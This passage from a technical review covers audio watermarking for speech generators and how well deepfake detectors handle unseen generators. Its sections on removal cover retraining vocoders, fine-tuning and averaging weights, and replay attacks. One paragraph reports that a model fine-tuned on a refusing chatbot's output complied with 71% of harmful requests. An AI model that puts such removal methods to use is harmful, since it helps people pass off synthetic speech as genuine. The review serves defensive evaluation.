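A digital signature can prevent most of these forgeries because it separates the ability to make a mark from the ability to check one. In Yang and colleagues' system, the signer uses a private key to sign a short message and hides both the message and the signature in the sound. Anyone with the matching public key can check them offline. The reader never accepted an unsigned clip or one checked against the wrong key, including in 30,480 wrong-key checks in the main test. Across eight test conditions, including MP3 compression and cutting off the end of the clip, it verified between 98.3% and 99.8% of 1,905 clips.

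With the signature and error correction, the hidden data come to 1,160 bits, compared with 16 for AudioSeal's ordinary payload. A clip must last at least 4.1 seconds, and the PESQ score falls to 3.82, compared with about 4.5 for AudioSeal.

By default, the signature covers only the message, so it would still verify if someone copied the hidden data into another recording. An optional mode also ties the signature to the sound of the clip. In that mode, the reader rejected all 195 copies placed in unrelated recordings and all 195 placed in the most similar recordings the researchers could find. KeyBound also ties its mark to the original speech, and copied marks almost never pass its check.

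Deliberate removal remains possible. Yang and colleagues do not claim to prevent it, and they report that small changes aimed at the public layout of the hidden data can make verification fail. Their mark also does poorly with neural codecs and changes of speed or pitch. A provider could combine it with a more robust mark such as AudioSeal, whose message remained readable in all 300 clips that carried both marks in their tests.

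The signer must keep the private key secret. A hosted service can do that, but an open generator on a user's computer can't, as with signed metadata. Marks from open generators can therefore be easy to forge even if they survive processing. Finding one shows at most that somebody ran the marking program on that clip, whether the voice was synthetic or real.

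## Can a mark be built into the released weights?

If a generator's own weights produce the mark, the code contains no marking step to delete, so the sceptics' point about control of the code no longer applies to that model. The remaining technical question is how long the mark lasts when someone who holds the weights tries to remove it.

Someone who wants to remove the mark can edit the code that runs the model, train the weights further on unmarked recordings, or replace the component that carries the mark, usually the waveform decoder, with an unmarked one. People also train models further for innocent reasons, such as adding a language. A mark that resists one of these changes may fail completely against another, so it matters which ones each method's developers tried.

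### Training the generator on marked recordings

In *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models*, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on marked recordings so that it would learn the mark. They used MusicGen, which generates music rather than speech but combines a language model with a codec decoder in the same way as Qwen3-TTS.

The language model learns only from tokens, so it can't pick up a mark that the codec discards. Epple and colleagues found that training on marked music can noticeably shift a generator's output, even with some marks that listeners can't hear, and they studied a mark's ability to survive conversion to tokens as one of the factors. San Roman and colleagues therefore proceeded in three steps:

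1. They retrained AudioSeal to survive EnCodec, the codec that MusicGen uses, by sending half of the training batches through it before the reader saw them. They also dropped the 16-bit message, so the new mark shows only whether it is present.
2. They marked 20,000 hours of licensed music, converted it to tokens and trained MusicGen on them from scratch.
3. They generated music with the ordinary code and ran the reader on the result.

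The detector found the mark in 98.6% of 15-second clips from the smaller of two models, with a false positive rate of 2 in 10,000. Listeners rated the clips about as highly as those from a model trained on unmarked music (84.1 and 83.7 out of 100). The mark was less robust than an ordinary AudioSeal mark added to finished audio. After AAC compression, the detector found 81% of the learned marks and 97% of the ordinary ones, and it also made more false positives with the learned marks.

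Replacing the decoder made little difference, because the mark is already in the tokens that the decoder receives. With a newly trained HiFi-GAN, a widely used vocoder, the reader still found 98.0% of marks. With a decoder of a quite different design, it found 95.1%, but the false positive rate rose to 4.3%.

Further training did far more damage. San Roman and colleagues trained the smaller model on a similar amount of unmarked music, for a tenth as many steps as in the original training. They varied the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights.

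| Further training | Marks found at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 | Distance from reference music |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 2.07 |
| Learning rate 0.000002 | 76.5% | 2.91 |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 45.6% | 3.15 |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 7.9% | 3.34 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 1.9% | 3.74 |
| New model trained from scratch on the unmarked music | – | 3.84 |

The paper's abstract reports a detection rate above 75% even after fine-tuning, but that holds only at the lowest learning rate. San Roman and colleagues argue that an attacker gains little by removing the mark instead of training a model from scratch. The last column gives the statistical distance between generated and reference music, and by the time the mark is gone, this distance is nearly as large for the fine-tuned model as for one trained from scratch.

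That reply is weak because starting from scratch would take about ten times as much training. The distance also seems to measure how closely the output resembles the original developer's music collection. A model that had learned a different collection perfectly would score badly too, so the figures don't show that the altered model sounds worse.

Some evidence suggests that marks can pass through training in speech models too. *AudioMarkNet* describes marks that people add to their own recordings so that a text-to-speech model fine-tuned on those recordings can be detected. The method worked on both open and commercial models. *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) reports that even simple echoes, designed without a neural network, can survive training.

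The main drawback of this route is that the developer has to train the generator from scratch. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) describes an alternative for images, which is to develop a mark for a generator's internal features and then train the generator or its decoder to reproduce it. A speech developer might be able to do the same with an existing model.

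### Fine-tuning the vocoder

Changing only the last component, the vocoder, takes much less computing. In *HiFi-GANw*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the vocoder HiFi-GAN to put one fixed message into everything it produces. According to Ren and colleagues, the fine-tuning rewarded the vocoder for making the message recoverable and for good speech quality. To change the message, the developer has to fine-tune again.

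*Collaborative Watermarking for Adversarial Speech Synthesis* (2023) describes an earlier method that embeds no message. Training a HiFi-GAN together with deepfake detectors made its speech easier for them to recognise, with little effect on how it sounded to listeners.

An attacker who has only a clip of the model's speech may be able to destroy such a mark by regenerating the clip, without touching the model's weights. Liu and colleagues put test patterns into speech, regenerated it with codecs, vocoders and speech enhancers, and found that no kind of pattern stayed reliable across all of them.

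Someone who holds the weights can also replace the marked vocoder. San Roman and colleagues therefore marked the language model instead, arguing that vocoders are easy to swap and need far less data and computing to train than language models do.

At least one vocoder with a built-in mark is publicly available. The Hugging Face user mlr2000 released it as *vocoder-large*, and every clip it generates is supposed to carry a fixed 50-bit message identifying that copy of the model. The vocoder uses the *VocBulwark* method, which leaves its original parameters unchanged. If the file stores the marking parameters separately, a user could bypass them and recover the unmarked vocoder.

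### Merging an adapter into the decoder

Ren and colleagues' method, P2Mark, avoids that problem by adding the marking parameters to the original ones before release, so the file contains only the sums.

A layer of a waveform decoder takes a list of numbers *x* and multiplies it by a table of weights *W0*. P2Mark adds a second path, called an adapter:

output = *W0*·*x* + *B*·*S*·*A*·*x*

Here *A* condenses *x* to a short list of *r* numbers, *S* multiplies each of them by its own factor, and *B* expands the result to the size of the layer's normal output. Without *S*, this is close to LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models efficiently. P2Mark adds the diagonal matrix *S* (all its entries off the diagonal are zero) and stores the message in its factors.

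Each position in the message has its own learned list of *r* numbers. To build *S* for a message of *l* bits, the program adds up the lists for the positions that hold a 1, divides the sum by the square root of *l*, and adds 1 to each result. Suppose *r* is 2, the message is 1010, and the lists for the first and third positions are (0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.6). Their sum is (0.6, 0.4), and dividing by √4 gives (0.3, 0.2), so the factors are 1.3 and 1.2. If *A* condenses an input to (2, −1), *S* changes it to (2.6, −1.2). With the message 0000, both factors would be 1 and the numbers would stay at (2, −1). The adapter therefore alters the sound whatever the message is, and the reader has to recover the message from the strength of each part of the alteration.

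During training, *W0* stays fixed. The program draws a new random message for every batch and adjusts *A*, *B*, the lists and the reader together. Improving the sound can weaken the mark, so when the two aims conflict, the program discards only the part of the sound-quality adjustment that would harm the mark. In the codec version, leaving out this rule lowered the PESQ quality score from 3.48 to 3.36 and bit accuracy from 100% to 98%.

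Before release, the developer chooses a message and computes *W0* + *B*·*S*·*A*. The sum has the same dimensions as *W0*, so the published decoder has the same structure as an unmarked one, and its code contains no marking step. The developer can produce another version with a different message in moments, without retraining. But everyone who downloads a given version gets the same message, so the message can identify the release but not the user.

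### Quality and robustness of P2Mark

Ren and colleagues built P2Mark into HiFi-GAN and into the decoder of the neural codec HiFi-Codec, and tested both on 1,000 clips of audiobook speech. The table gives PESQ scores, and bit accuracy was 100% for every mark listed.

| Mark | Vocoder | Codec decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 3.52 |
| P2Mark, 16 bits | 3.21 | 3.48 |
| P2Mark, 32 bits | 3.04 | 3.42 |
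| AudioSeal, added afterwards | 3.17 | 3.45 |
| WavMark, added afterwards | 3.09 | 3.32 |

For a 16-bit message, building the mark into the weights reduces quality no more than adding one later. Longer messages are harder to embed, and training had difficulty converging at 64 bits.

The same mark held up about as well as the older ones to ordinary processing, even though Ren and colleagues had not simulated any damage during training:

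| Processing | P2Mark, vocoder | P2Mark, codec | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 128 kbit/s | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| AAC, 128 kbit/s | 100% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| White noise | 60% | 55% | 62% | 50% |
| Only frequencies above 1,500 Hz kept | 99% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Only 500 to 1,500 Hz kept | 76% | 72% | 100% | 50% |
| Only frequencies below 500 Hz kept | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
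| Echo | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The comparison may be unfair to AudioSeal, since Kazempourradi and colleagues read its message almost perfectly after AAC compression. The tests also left out pitch changes, speed changes and neural codecs, which have hurt other marks most. P2Mark survived resampling, but only from 24,000 samples per second up to 44,100 and back, which removes nothing from the audio. Conversion to the 8,000 samples per second of a phone line could do much more damage because it removes the higher frequencies, where Ren and colleagues suspect their mark mostly sits.

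### Which attacks on the weights have researchers tried?

All those tests alter the sound after the model has produced it. The next table covers what a user can do to the model itself.

| Method | Component with the mark | Editing the code | Further training | Replacing the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Roman and colleagues | Language model | No marking step to delete | Tested: between 2% and 77% of marks found | Tested: at least 95% of marks found |
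| Cheng and colleagues (HiFi-GANw) | Vocoder | No marking step to delete | Later papers on P2Mark and MusicGen mention no test | Should remove the mark |
| Ren and colleagues (P2Mark) | Vocoder or codec decoder | No marking step to delete | Not tested | Not tested, but should remove the mark |

Ren and colleagues support their conclusion that users can't remove P2Mark's watermark just by altering the code. They don't support the broader claim in their introduction, that P2Mark makes it "impossible for users to delete the watermarks in open-source scenarios", because they leave attacks by people who can inspect the weights to future work. Anyone who downloads an open model can inspect its weights.

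Replacing a marked vocoder looks quite feasible. The attacker computes mel-spectrograms of genuine recordings and trains a new vocoder to turn them back into the recordings. This doesn't require the marked model's secrets. Ren and colleagues trained their own unmarked HiFi-GAN this way on LibriTTS, a public collection of about 585 hours of speech, using eight graphics processors of a type introduced in 2017. Many attackers wouldn't need to train anything. F5-TTS, an open speech generator, already relies on a separately published vocoder called Vocos, and if its developers released a marked version, users could keep using the old one.

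A codec decoder is somewhat better protected, since a replacement has to decode the same tokens. But an attacker can get matching pairs of tokens and genuine sound to train one by running recordings through the codec's encoder. A developer could withhold the encoder, much as Microsoft withheld the component for creating new voices in VibeVoice-Realtime. However, a generator that clones a voice by converting a sample to tokens and continuing from them needs the encoder to work.

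P2Mark also requires the developer to keep the original decoder private. If *W0* is already public because the developer started from somebody else's codec, users can replace the marked decoder with it.

Publishing several versions with different messages creates another weakness. Subtracting one version's weights from another's cancels *W0* and leaves *B*·(*S1* − *S2*)·*A*, which exposes some of the directions in which the adapter changes the sound. Averaging two versions would leave every bit on which they differ halfway between 0 and 1, so the reader could decode those bits no better than chance.

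### Learned marks in text models

Researchers have studied further training more thoroughly in text models. A common text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes green words slightly more likely. Text with unusually many green words is probably marked. Users of an open model can skip the step that favours green words. So Gu, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to imitate the marked version until it favoured green words without that step (*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, 2023).

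The copy learned the stronger marks well. In one setting, the typical 200-token text had a green-word count that unmarked text would reach by chance about 7 times in a billion. The mark also survived changes to the settings that control how the model picks words. Subtler marks took much more training to learn. But when Gu and colleagues trained the marked copy further on ordinary web text, the mark disappeared.

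Gu and colleagues suggest that learned marks could still be useful in models that people are unlikely to fine-tune, such as finished chatbots. People are more likely to fine-tune speech generators, since this is a standard way to add a voice or a language, and the volunteers who preserved VibeVoice published code for doing it. A user who fine-tunes a model for one of these purposes could erase the mark by accident.

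The loss might also be uneven. According to *OpenStamp* (2026), a text model fine-tuned to follow instructions can keep a strong mark in general text but a weaker one in its answers to instructions. A speech generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings might similarly keep its mark in other voices but lose it in that person's, the voice that matters in impersonation. *OpenStamp* also covers quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. People who run open models at home routinely use quantisation, but neither San Roman and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues tested it.

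Training can copy a mark as well as erase it. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on marked answers from a different chatbot, one that refused harmful requests. The fine-tuned model complied with 71% of harmful requests, often in text that carried the chatbot's mark. If this also works with speech, someone could train an unmarked generator on a marked one's output and have its clips blamed on the wrong developer, although the mark would still correctly identify them as synthetic.

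### Training a mark to resist erasure

*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines why further training erases marks in text models. Training on ordinary text destroyed the mark, but training on marked text preserved it. Ordinary text contains many of the words that the mark makes less likely, so learning to predict them pushes the weights back toward their unmarked values.

While embedding the mark, OpenMark uses text full of disfavoured words to estimate which change to the weights would erase it, and trains the model to keep the mark despite that change. It trains the detector at the same time, so the detector looks for the pattern the model has actually learned instead of one fixed in advance.

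Before any tampering, OpenMark's reader found 92% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The next figures use a more lenient rate of 5%:

| Change to the model | OpenMark | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps of further training | 70% | 48% |
| 1,500 steps of further training | 37% | 23% |
| Weights averaged equally with an unmarked model's | 57% | 34% |

OpenMark considerably slows the loss of the mark but doesn't stop it, and an attacker can always train for longer. At 1,500 steps, the detector is still about seven times as likely to flag a marked text as an unmarked one. That could help a developer who already suspects a particular text, but it would be useless to a platform because the detector would also flag 5% of all genuine material.

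The idea could apply to generators like MusicGen, whose language models also choose tokens from a fixed list. But it does not protect a mark in a decoder that the user can replace.

### A proof that some marks can't be removed

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, tried to prove their watermark robust rather than test it against one attack after another. In the models they used, each token in the vocabulary has a bias, a number in the last layer that makes the token more or less likely regardless of context. They add a small random number to every bias before release and keep these numbers secret. To check a text, someone who has the secret numbers adds up those for each distinct token in it, and a high total indicates the mark.

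To remove the mark, an attacker must move the biases back towards their original values, but can see only the marked ones. Christ and colleagues assume that, as far as the attacker knows, the originals could lie in any direction from the released values. With tens of thousands of tokens, there are as many independent directions, so almost any change the attacker makes will be nearly perpendicular to the direction that removes the mark and will barely weaken it.

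Moving far enough in the right direction by luck requires a change much larger than the one that added the mark. For a vocabulary of *n* tokens, the required ratio between the two changes grows like √*n* divided by √(log *n*), which is about 57 for 50,000 tokens, ignoring constants. The proof measures loss of quality by distance from the original biases, so a model altered this much counts as ruined.

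In experiments with two versions of Meta's open model OPT, Christ and colleagues needed about 300 tokens of text to detect the mark reliably. Their strongest attack halved the detection rate only when it had reduced the quality score to 0 out of 100.

For a reader that sees only text, the proof covers only attackers who change nothing except the last layer's biases. Many open models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, have no such biases, so anyone who finds them in a marked copy can recognise them as the mark and delete them, as Xue and colleagues point out. The proof assumes that the attacker does not know the original values exactly, but in these models they were all zero.

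### Is the attacker uncertain about good speech?

Christ and colleagues say they need the assumption because an attacker who already knows what high-quality output looks like can ignore the marked model and train another. The assumption also makes their result consistent with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, in which an attacker who can judge quality can remove any mark.

The assumption is hard to defend for waveform decoders. A genuine recording can serve as the training target for its own mel-spectrogram, and public collections contain hundreds of hours of such recordings. An attacker can therefore train a substitute decoder without knowing the original weights, so uncertainty about those weights gives little protection.

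The assumption is more plausible for the language model inside a speech generator. This model has to learn pronunciation, rhythm and how to imitate unfamiliar voices, which takes much more data and computing than learning to turn tokens into sound, so many people who could replace a vocoder could not replace this model. They might still be able to fine-tune it on public recordings until the mark faded, which takes much less data and computing than training a new one. They don't need to do either while good unmarked generators are available.

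Christ and colleagues' method would also give a smaller margin in speech. Each code in Qwen3-TTS comes from a table of 2,048 entries, and for a vocabulary of that size the factor falls from 57 to about 14. Anyone checking for the mark would also have to recover the codes from the audio, and processing often changes them.

A mark in the language model is therefore more likely to survive open release than one in the decoder. However, the best evidence for such a mark comes from music rather than speech, and further training weakens the mark.

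### Marks that depend on how the user runs the model

Some recent methods add the mark during generation without changing any weights. In *AudioNoisePrints*, Tse, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that speech from F5-TTS and Matcha-TTS, two generators that refine random noise into a mel-spectrogram, still resembles the particular noise it came from. A service can therefore start from a secret noise pattern and later check whether a clip resembles that pattern more than it resembles 500 random ones.

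This does not reduce sound quality, and accuracy after ordinary compression was around 99%. The mark also withstood speed changes better than AudioSeal, which failed after a 1% change, but an echo reduced accuracy to chance. A match is not conclusive, because an unrelated clip would score higher than all 500 comparison patterns about once in 501 tries.

None of this helps when users run the model themselves. Unless they deliberately load the secret pattern, the program draws fresh noise and the speech has no mark. A developer could write the pattern into the published code, but users could replace it with random noise by editing one line. Tse and colleagues list the absence of retraining as an advantage, which it is for a hosted service, but in an open release it means that the weights contain no mark.

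Token-level marks have the same limitation. Like the green list for text, they favour certain codec tokens as the language model generates speech, so a user who samples tokens in the ordinary way produces unmarked speech. Most of the token-level marks that Liu and colleagues review can be detected but carry no message.

Although a model can't learn a starting noise pattern, a language model can learn to prefer certain tokens. A developer could apply a token-level mark in private and train the public model to imitate the marked output, as Gu and colleagues did with text. The public model would then produce the mark under ordinary sampling, and because the mark is in the tokens, it could survive a change of decoder. It would still be vulnerable to further training.

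### One cleaned copy is enough

Even a fragile mark in the weights is harder to remove than a marking step in the code. Users can delete a line of code in seconds, but fine-tuning the mark away requires recordings, a suitable graphics card and some knowledge. If this extra difficulty raised the share of open-model users who keep their marks from 50% to 90%, coverage in the earlier example would rise from about 50% to 60%.

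But only one person has to remove the mark and upload the cleaned weights. Everyone else can then download them as easily as the original, just as people now download VibeVoice from mirrors. The 90% figure would then depend on how many people found the cleaned copy and preferred it.

Sites that host models could make such copies harder to find. A site could generate a few dozen clips from an uploaded model and run the developer's reader on them to check whether the mark was still there, without analysing the weights. The site would need to know which model the upload came from and have access to the right reader, and the check wouldn't cover copies shared elsewhere.

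## Do deepfake detectors recognise speech from unseen generators?

A deepfake detector classifies a clip by its sound rather than by a watermark, so it needs no cooperation from the people who built or ran the generator. It can check speech from a model that never had a mark, from a copy of Chatterbox whose user switched the marking off, or from a hosted service after someone has removed the mark. Platforms also don't have to guess which company's watermark reader to try. If detectors were reliable enough, platforms could identify most synthetic speech even if the sceptics are right that marking open models is futile.

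Relying on detectors to recognise speech from unseen generators assumes that traces of synthesis carry over from known generators to new ones. Developers can train a detector only on existing fakes, but a deceiver can use a model released after that training. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, calls unseen methods of generation the hardest problem in the field. King also expects every detector to flag some genuine speech by mistake.

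### How a current detector works

Most current detectors combine a large pretrained speech model with a small classifier. A common pairing is XLS-R, which has about 300 million parameters, and AASIST, which is roughly a thousandth of that size. Meta trained XLS-R on 436,000 hours of unlabelled speech in 128 languages by hiding parts of each recording and training the model to work out what was missing. XLS-R thereby learned in detail how speech normally sounds.

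Checking a clip takes four steps:

1. The program cuts the clip to four seconds, or pads it if it is shorter.
2. XLS-R converts the sound into a sequence of lists of numbers, one for each short slice of time.
3. AASIST looks for patterns across these lists and combines them into a single score.
4. The program compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the clip.

Developers train the classifier on clips labelled genuine or fake, and often adjust the pretrained model as well. Labelled fakes cover only a little of the variety in speech. The training set of ASVspoof 2019, a widely used collection, has 25,380 clips, but its fakes come from just six generators. A pretrained model makes up for some of this. In *Teffic-Audio*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several designs on the same data and measured the equal error rate (EER), at which the share of fakes missed equals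 the share of genuine speech flagged as fake. Across 14 test collections, AASIST alone had an EER of 15.7%, compared with 1.5% for a design with a large pretrained model.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A detector can learn to use any difference between the genuine and fake clips in its training data, even one that has nothing to do with synthesis. King describes several such accidental differences. In the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof collections, genuine clips tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end, so a detector can score well by measuring silence. Some fakes contain digital silence, where the signal drops to exactly zero, which almost never happens in a real room. In another collection, genuine and fake clips differ in loudness. A watermark that appears mostly on one group can mislead a detector in the same way.

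These shortcuts raise a detector's score only when the test clips have the same quirks as the training clips. Attackers can also exploit them easily. King cites an attack that fooled a detector by adding noise to the fakes or by replacing digital silence with recorded room noise. Developers can remove a shortcut they know about, for example by trimming silences before training, but they may not know about others.

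King suggests relying less on examples of fakes, because they tie a detector to the generators that made them. In one-class training, the detector learns a tight boundary around genuine speech and treats anything outside it as suspicious. The release of a new generator doesn't change how people speak, so the boundary should still apply. But genuine recordings vary widely, and phones and video-call software now process many of them with neural networks that can leave traces like a generator's.

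### Fakes that people found online

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on clips whose authenticity people had doubted. They collected 56.5 hours of audio from 2024, in 42 languages, from posts that X users had flagged and from uploads to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists and the public used.

Chandra and colleagues' main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table covers three open detectors that had done almost perfectly on ASVspoof 2019. For the last column, they trained each detector further on 60% of the new collection and tested it on the rest.

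| Detector | AUC on ASVspoof 2019 | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (uses a pretrained model) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The detectors' average AUC fell by 48%. A 50% fall from a perfect AUC of 1.0 would leave a detector no better than chance. AASIST did slightly worse than chance, rating genuine clips as more suspicious than fake ones more than half the time.

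The detectors' recovery after further training is evidence that the fakes still contained usable traces. The detectors had previously learned the wrong traces, or too few. But the training and test clips came from the same year and the same sources, so the recovery is little evidence that the retrained detectors would recognise fakes from later generators. The best commercial detector classified 89% of clips correctly, compared with 82% to 86% for the retrained open detectors.

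Users often submitted clips because they couldn't judge them, so the collection is probably harder to classify than everyday audio. But the labels favour commercial detectors, because when the labelling team couldn't trace a clip's source, they called it fake only if they heard signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

### Changing the generator and the speaker

Clips found online differ from training data in many ways at once, so they can't show which difference caused the failure. *TWINSHIFT* (Hong, Chung and colleagues, 2025) first separated two of these differences, the generator and the speaker. It trained four detectors on fakes from F5-TTS, then tested them on fakes from F5-TTS and another generator, HierSpeech++, with familiar and new speakers. The table gives the average EER.

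| | Familiar speakers | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar generator | 1% | 5% |
| New generator | 40% | 55% |

Switching to a new generator hurt the detectors' performance far more than switching to new speakers. When both changed, the detectors did worse than guessing, so the differences they had learned between real and fake speech now led them to the wrong answer.

Hong and colleagues built the main benchmark, TwinShift, from six groups of clips, each with its own generator and speakers. They trained detectors on one group and tested them on the others, so the generator and the speakers changed together. Detectors trained on the MeloTTS group had EERs of 1% to 4% on ParlerTTS, but 75% to 84% on OZSpeech.

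Hong and colleagues attribute the failures to the change of generator and speakers, but the source of the genuine recordings may also matter. The genuine speech in the MeloTTS, ParlerTTS and ElevenLabs groups comes from the same two collections. Detectors trained on one of these three groups had EERs below 17% on the other two, and above 22% on every group with genuine speech from elsewhere. The detectors may have partly learned to recognise the collections, much as detectors trained on ASVspoof may have relied on its silences.

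All four detectors were also small models that were not built on a large pretrained speech model, so TwinShift's error rates are too high to represent the best current designs. TwinShift is still good evidence that detectors can fail completely on an unseen generator.

### Tests on recent generators

In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (January 2026) tested three detectors that do use pretrained models. One builds on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and the other two build on XLS-R. For the test, they generated 4,000 clips of everyday dialogue with each of three recent text-to-speech systems.

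| Generator | Whisper-based detector | XLS-R with SLS | XLS-R with AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dia2 | 27% | 7% | 9% |
| Maya1 | 36% | 18% | 20% |
| MeloTTS | 17% | 27% | 23% |

These EERs are much lower than those in TwinShift, but no detector did best on all three generators. The Whisper-based detector was the weakest on Dia2 and Maya1 and the strongest on MeloTTS. A platform could run several detectors together, but if it flagged every clip that any of them classified as fake, it would also flag every real clip that any of them misclassified.

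The results were worse when Singh and colleagues set a strict threshold that let only 1% of fakes through. The detectors then flagged between 16% and 85% of genuine speech as fake, depending on the pairing. Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI, a company whose own detector had an F1 score above 0.98 out of 1 on all three generators. They don't report its EER or its result at the strict setting, so readers can't compare it properly with the others.

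In June, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported a much wider test in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, using English speech from 84 generators in the MLAAD collection. They left XLS-R unchanged and trained a simple classifier, a weighted sum of its outputs, on ASVspoof 2019. On average, the classifier recognised 88.8% of each generator's clips as fake, and for half of the generators it recognised at least 93%.

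This is surprisingly good for such a simple detector with training data from 2019, and it is some of the best evidence that traces of synthesis carry over to unseen generators. But the share of clips it caught ranged from 39% for Deepgram to 100%, with 48% for Kyutai and 52% for the smaller VibeVoice model. The worst results matter more than the average because someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that the detector often misses.

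The average is probably too high for two reasons. Pagon and colleagues tried each layer of XLS-R and reported the one that did best on these same generators, but nobody could choose a layer that way for a generator that doesn't exist yet. They also found that the detector did best on generators whose output, as XLS-R represents it, was closer to the fakes in ASVspoof 2019 than to genuine speech. Some of the 84 generators may therefore not differ much from those in ASVspoof 2019.

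The audit also has no false positive rate for the 84 generators because that part of the test contained only fakes, so a detector that labelled every clip as fake would have scored 100%.

### How much the best detectors have improved

The 2024 research challenge *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on unseen generators and speakers at a much larger scale. Its genuine speech came from many speakers in varied recording conditions, and contributors supplied the fakes after testing them on stand-in detectors. According to *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), the training set has 400 speakers and 8 methods of making fakes, and the final test set has 737 new speakers, 16 methods and 680,774 clips. None of the test methods appears in the training set.

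In one version of the challenge, entrants could use only the official training data and no pretrained models, as *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) explains. Under those rules, the organisers' baseline, AASIST, had an EER of 29%, according to *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), a report by one of the competing teams. The team's own system still had an EER of 28%, but it performed much better in the version that allowed outside data.

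By July 2026, Lin and colleagues' detector, Teffic-Audio, had an EER of 1.4% on the same test, and a commercial detector from Modulate reached 0.4%. Both results come from a public leaderboard that combines 14 test collections, where Teffic-Audio had the lowest overall EER, 1.5%. The improvement over the 2024 baseline is very large, although the comparison isn't like for like because Lin and colleagues used a pretrained model and far more training data.

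Lin and colleagues kept the design fixed and improved the training in stages, which shows where the gains came from:

| Training | EER over all 14 collections | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Many collections of fakes, sampled at random | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Balanced sampling of generators and sources | 6.5% | 17.8% |
| More genuine speech | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Varied simulated damage to the clips | 1.5% | 1.4% |

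The last stage put the existing clips through compression, echoes, noise, filters and lost packets, as phone calls and uploads do, and added no new fakes. This removed most of the remaining errors, so the detector must have been failing mainly on processed audio and much less on unfamiliar synthesis methods.

The training data included parts of several of the 14 collections, which probably makes the result look better than it should. But the EERs were also low on two collections that are not on the training list, at 1.3% on In-the-Wild (clips from the internet) and 0.3% on SONAR. A more serious limitation is that all 14 collections date from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show how Teffic-Audio would do on Dia2 or VibeVoice.

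Other developers make harder training examples from existing clips. In *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) passed the clips in ASVspoof 2019 through a neural codec called SemantiCodec. A reconstructed genuine clip sounds almost the same as the original but contains faint traces of synthesis. The detector learned to treat these clips as fake, so it had to find subtler differences. Together with changes to the detector's design and training, this lowered the average EER over five test collections from 15.8% to 8.2%. On fakes made with neural codecs, which many current generators use, the EER was still 20%.

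By design, the method trains the detector to flag a real person's speech if the recording has passed through a neural codec. These EERs don't measure that drawback.

### Language, compression and loudspeakers

*AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) tested one detector, XLS-R with AASIST trained on ASVspoof 2019, on 31 collections to find out which conditions it handles poorly. The threshold stayed the same throughout. This matters because an EER assumes the best threshold for each test, while a platform has to pick one before it knows what it will receive. On the leaderboard, a detector from the company Whispeak has an average EER of 3.0% across 14 collections if each gets its own threshold, and 8.1% if they all share one.

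**Language.** Zhu and colleagues' detector classified about 80% of clips correctly in two multilingual collections dominated by European languages, but only 26% in a Japanese one. The Japanese clips were also recorded in less controlled conditions, so language may not be the only cause. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, retrained detectors were 7 percentage points less accurate on non-English speech than on English. This gap seems to be narrowing. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and Meng (2026) report EERs of 3.9% to 5.7% on languages absent from their detector's training data.

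In Zhu and colleagues' tests, detectors stayed above 90% accuracy after ordinary telephone processing, but the heavier mix of compression in ASVspoof 5 caused more errors. The work on Teffic-Audio suggests that simulating damage to the audio during training can solve much of this problem. Background music, which anyone can add to a clip, may be harder to handle. Chandra and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of retrained detectors by 18 points, mostly by making them miss fakes.

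The same detector flagged 82% of genuine recordings after speech-enhancement software had processed them. Many of these programs rebuild speech with a neural network, so the detector was right that a machine had produced the sound, even though a person had said the words. Any detector that learns to recognise vocoders and codecs has this problem, because it can't tell from their traces whether someone invented the speech or only enhanced a recording.

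A deceiver can also use a replay attack, which means playing a fake through a loudspeaker and re-recording it. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, in six languages and with speech from four text-to-speech models. The best detector's equal error rate (EER) rose from 4.7% to 18.2%, and nearly all the new errors were missed fakes. It caught every original clip from one generator, XTTS v2, but only 59% of the re-recorded ones. Its accuracy on genuine clips fell only from 98.3% to 97.7%.

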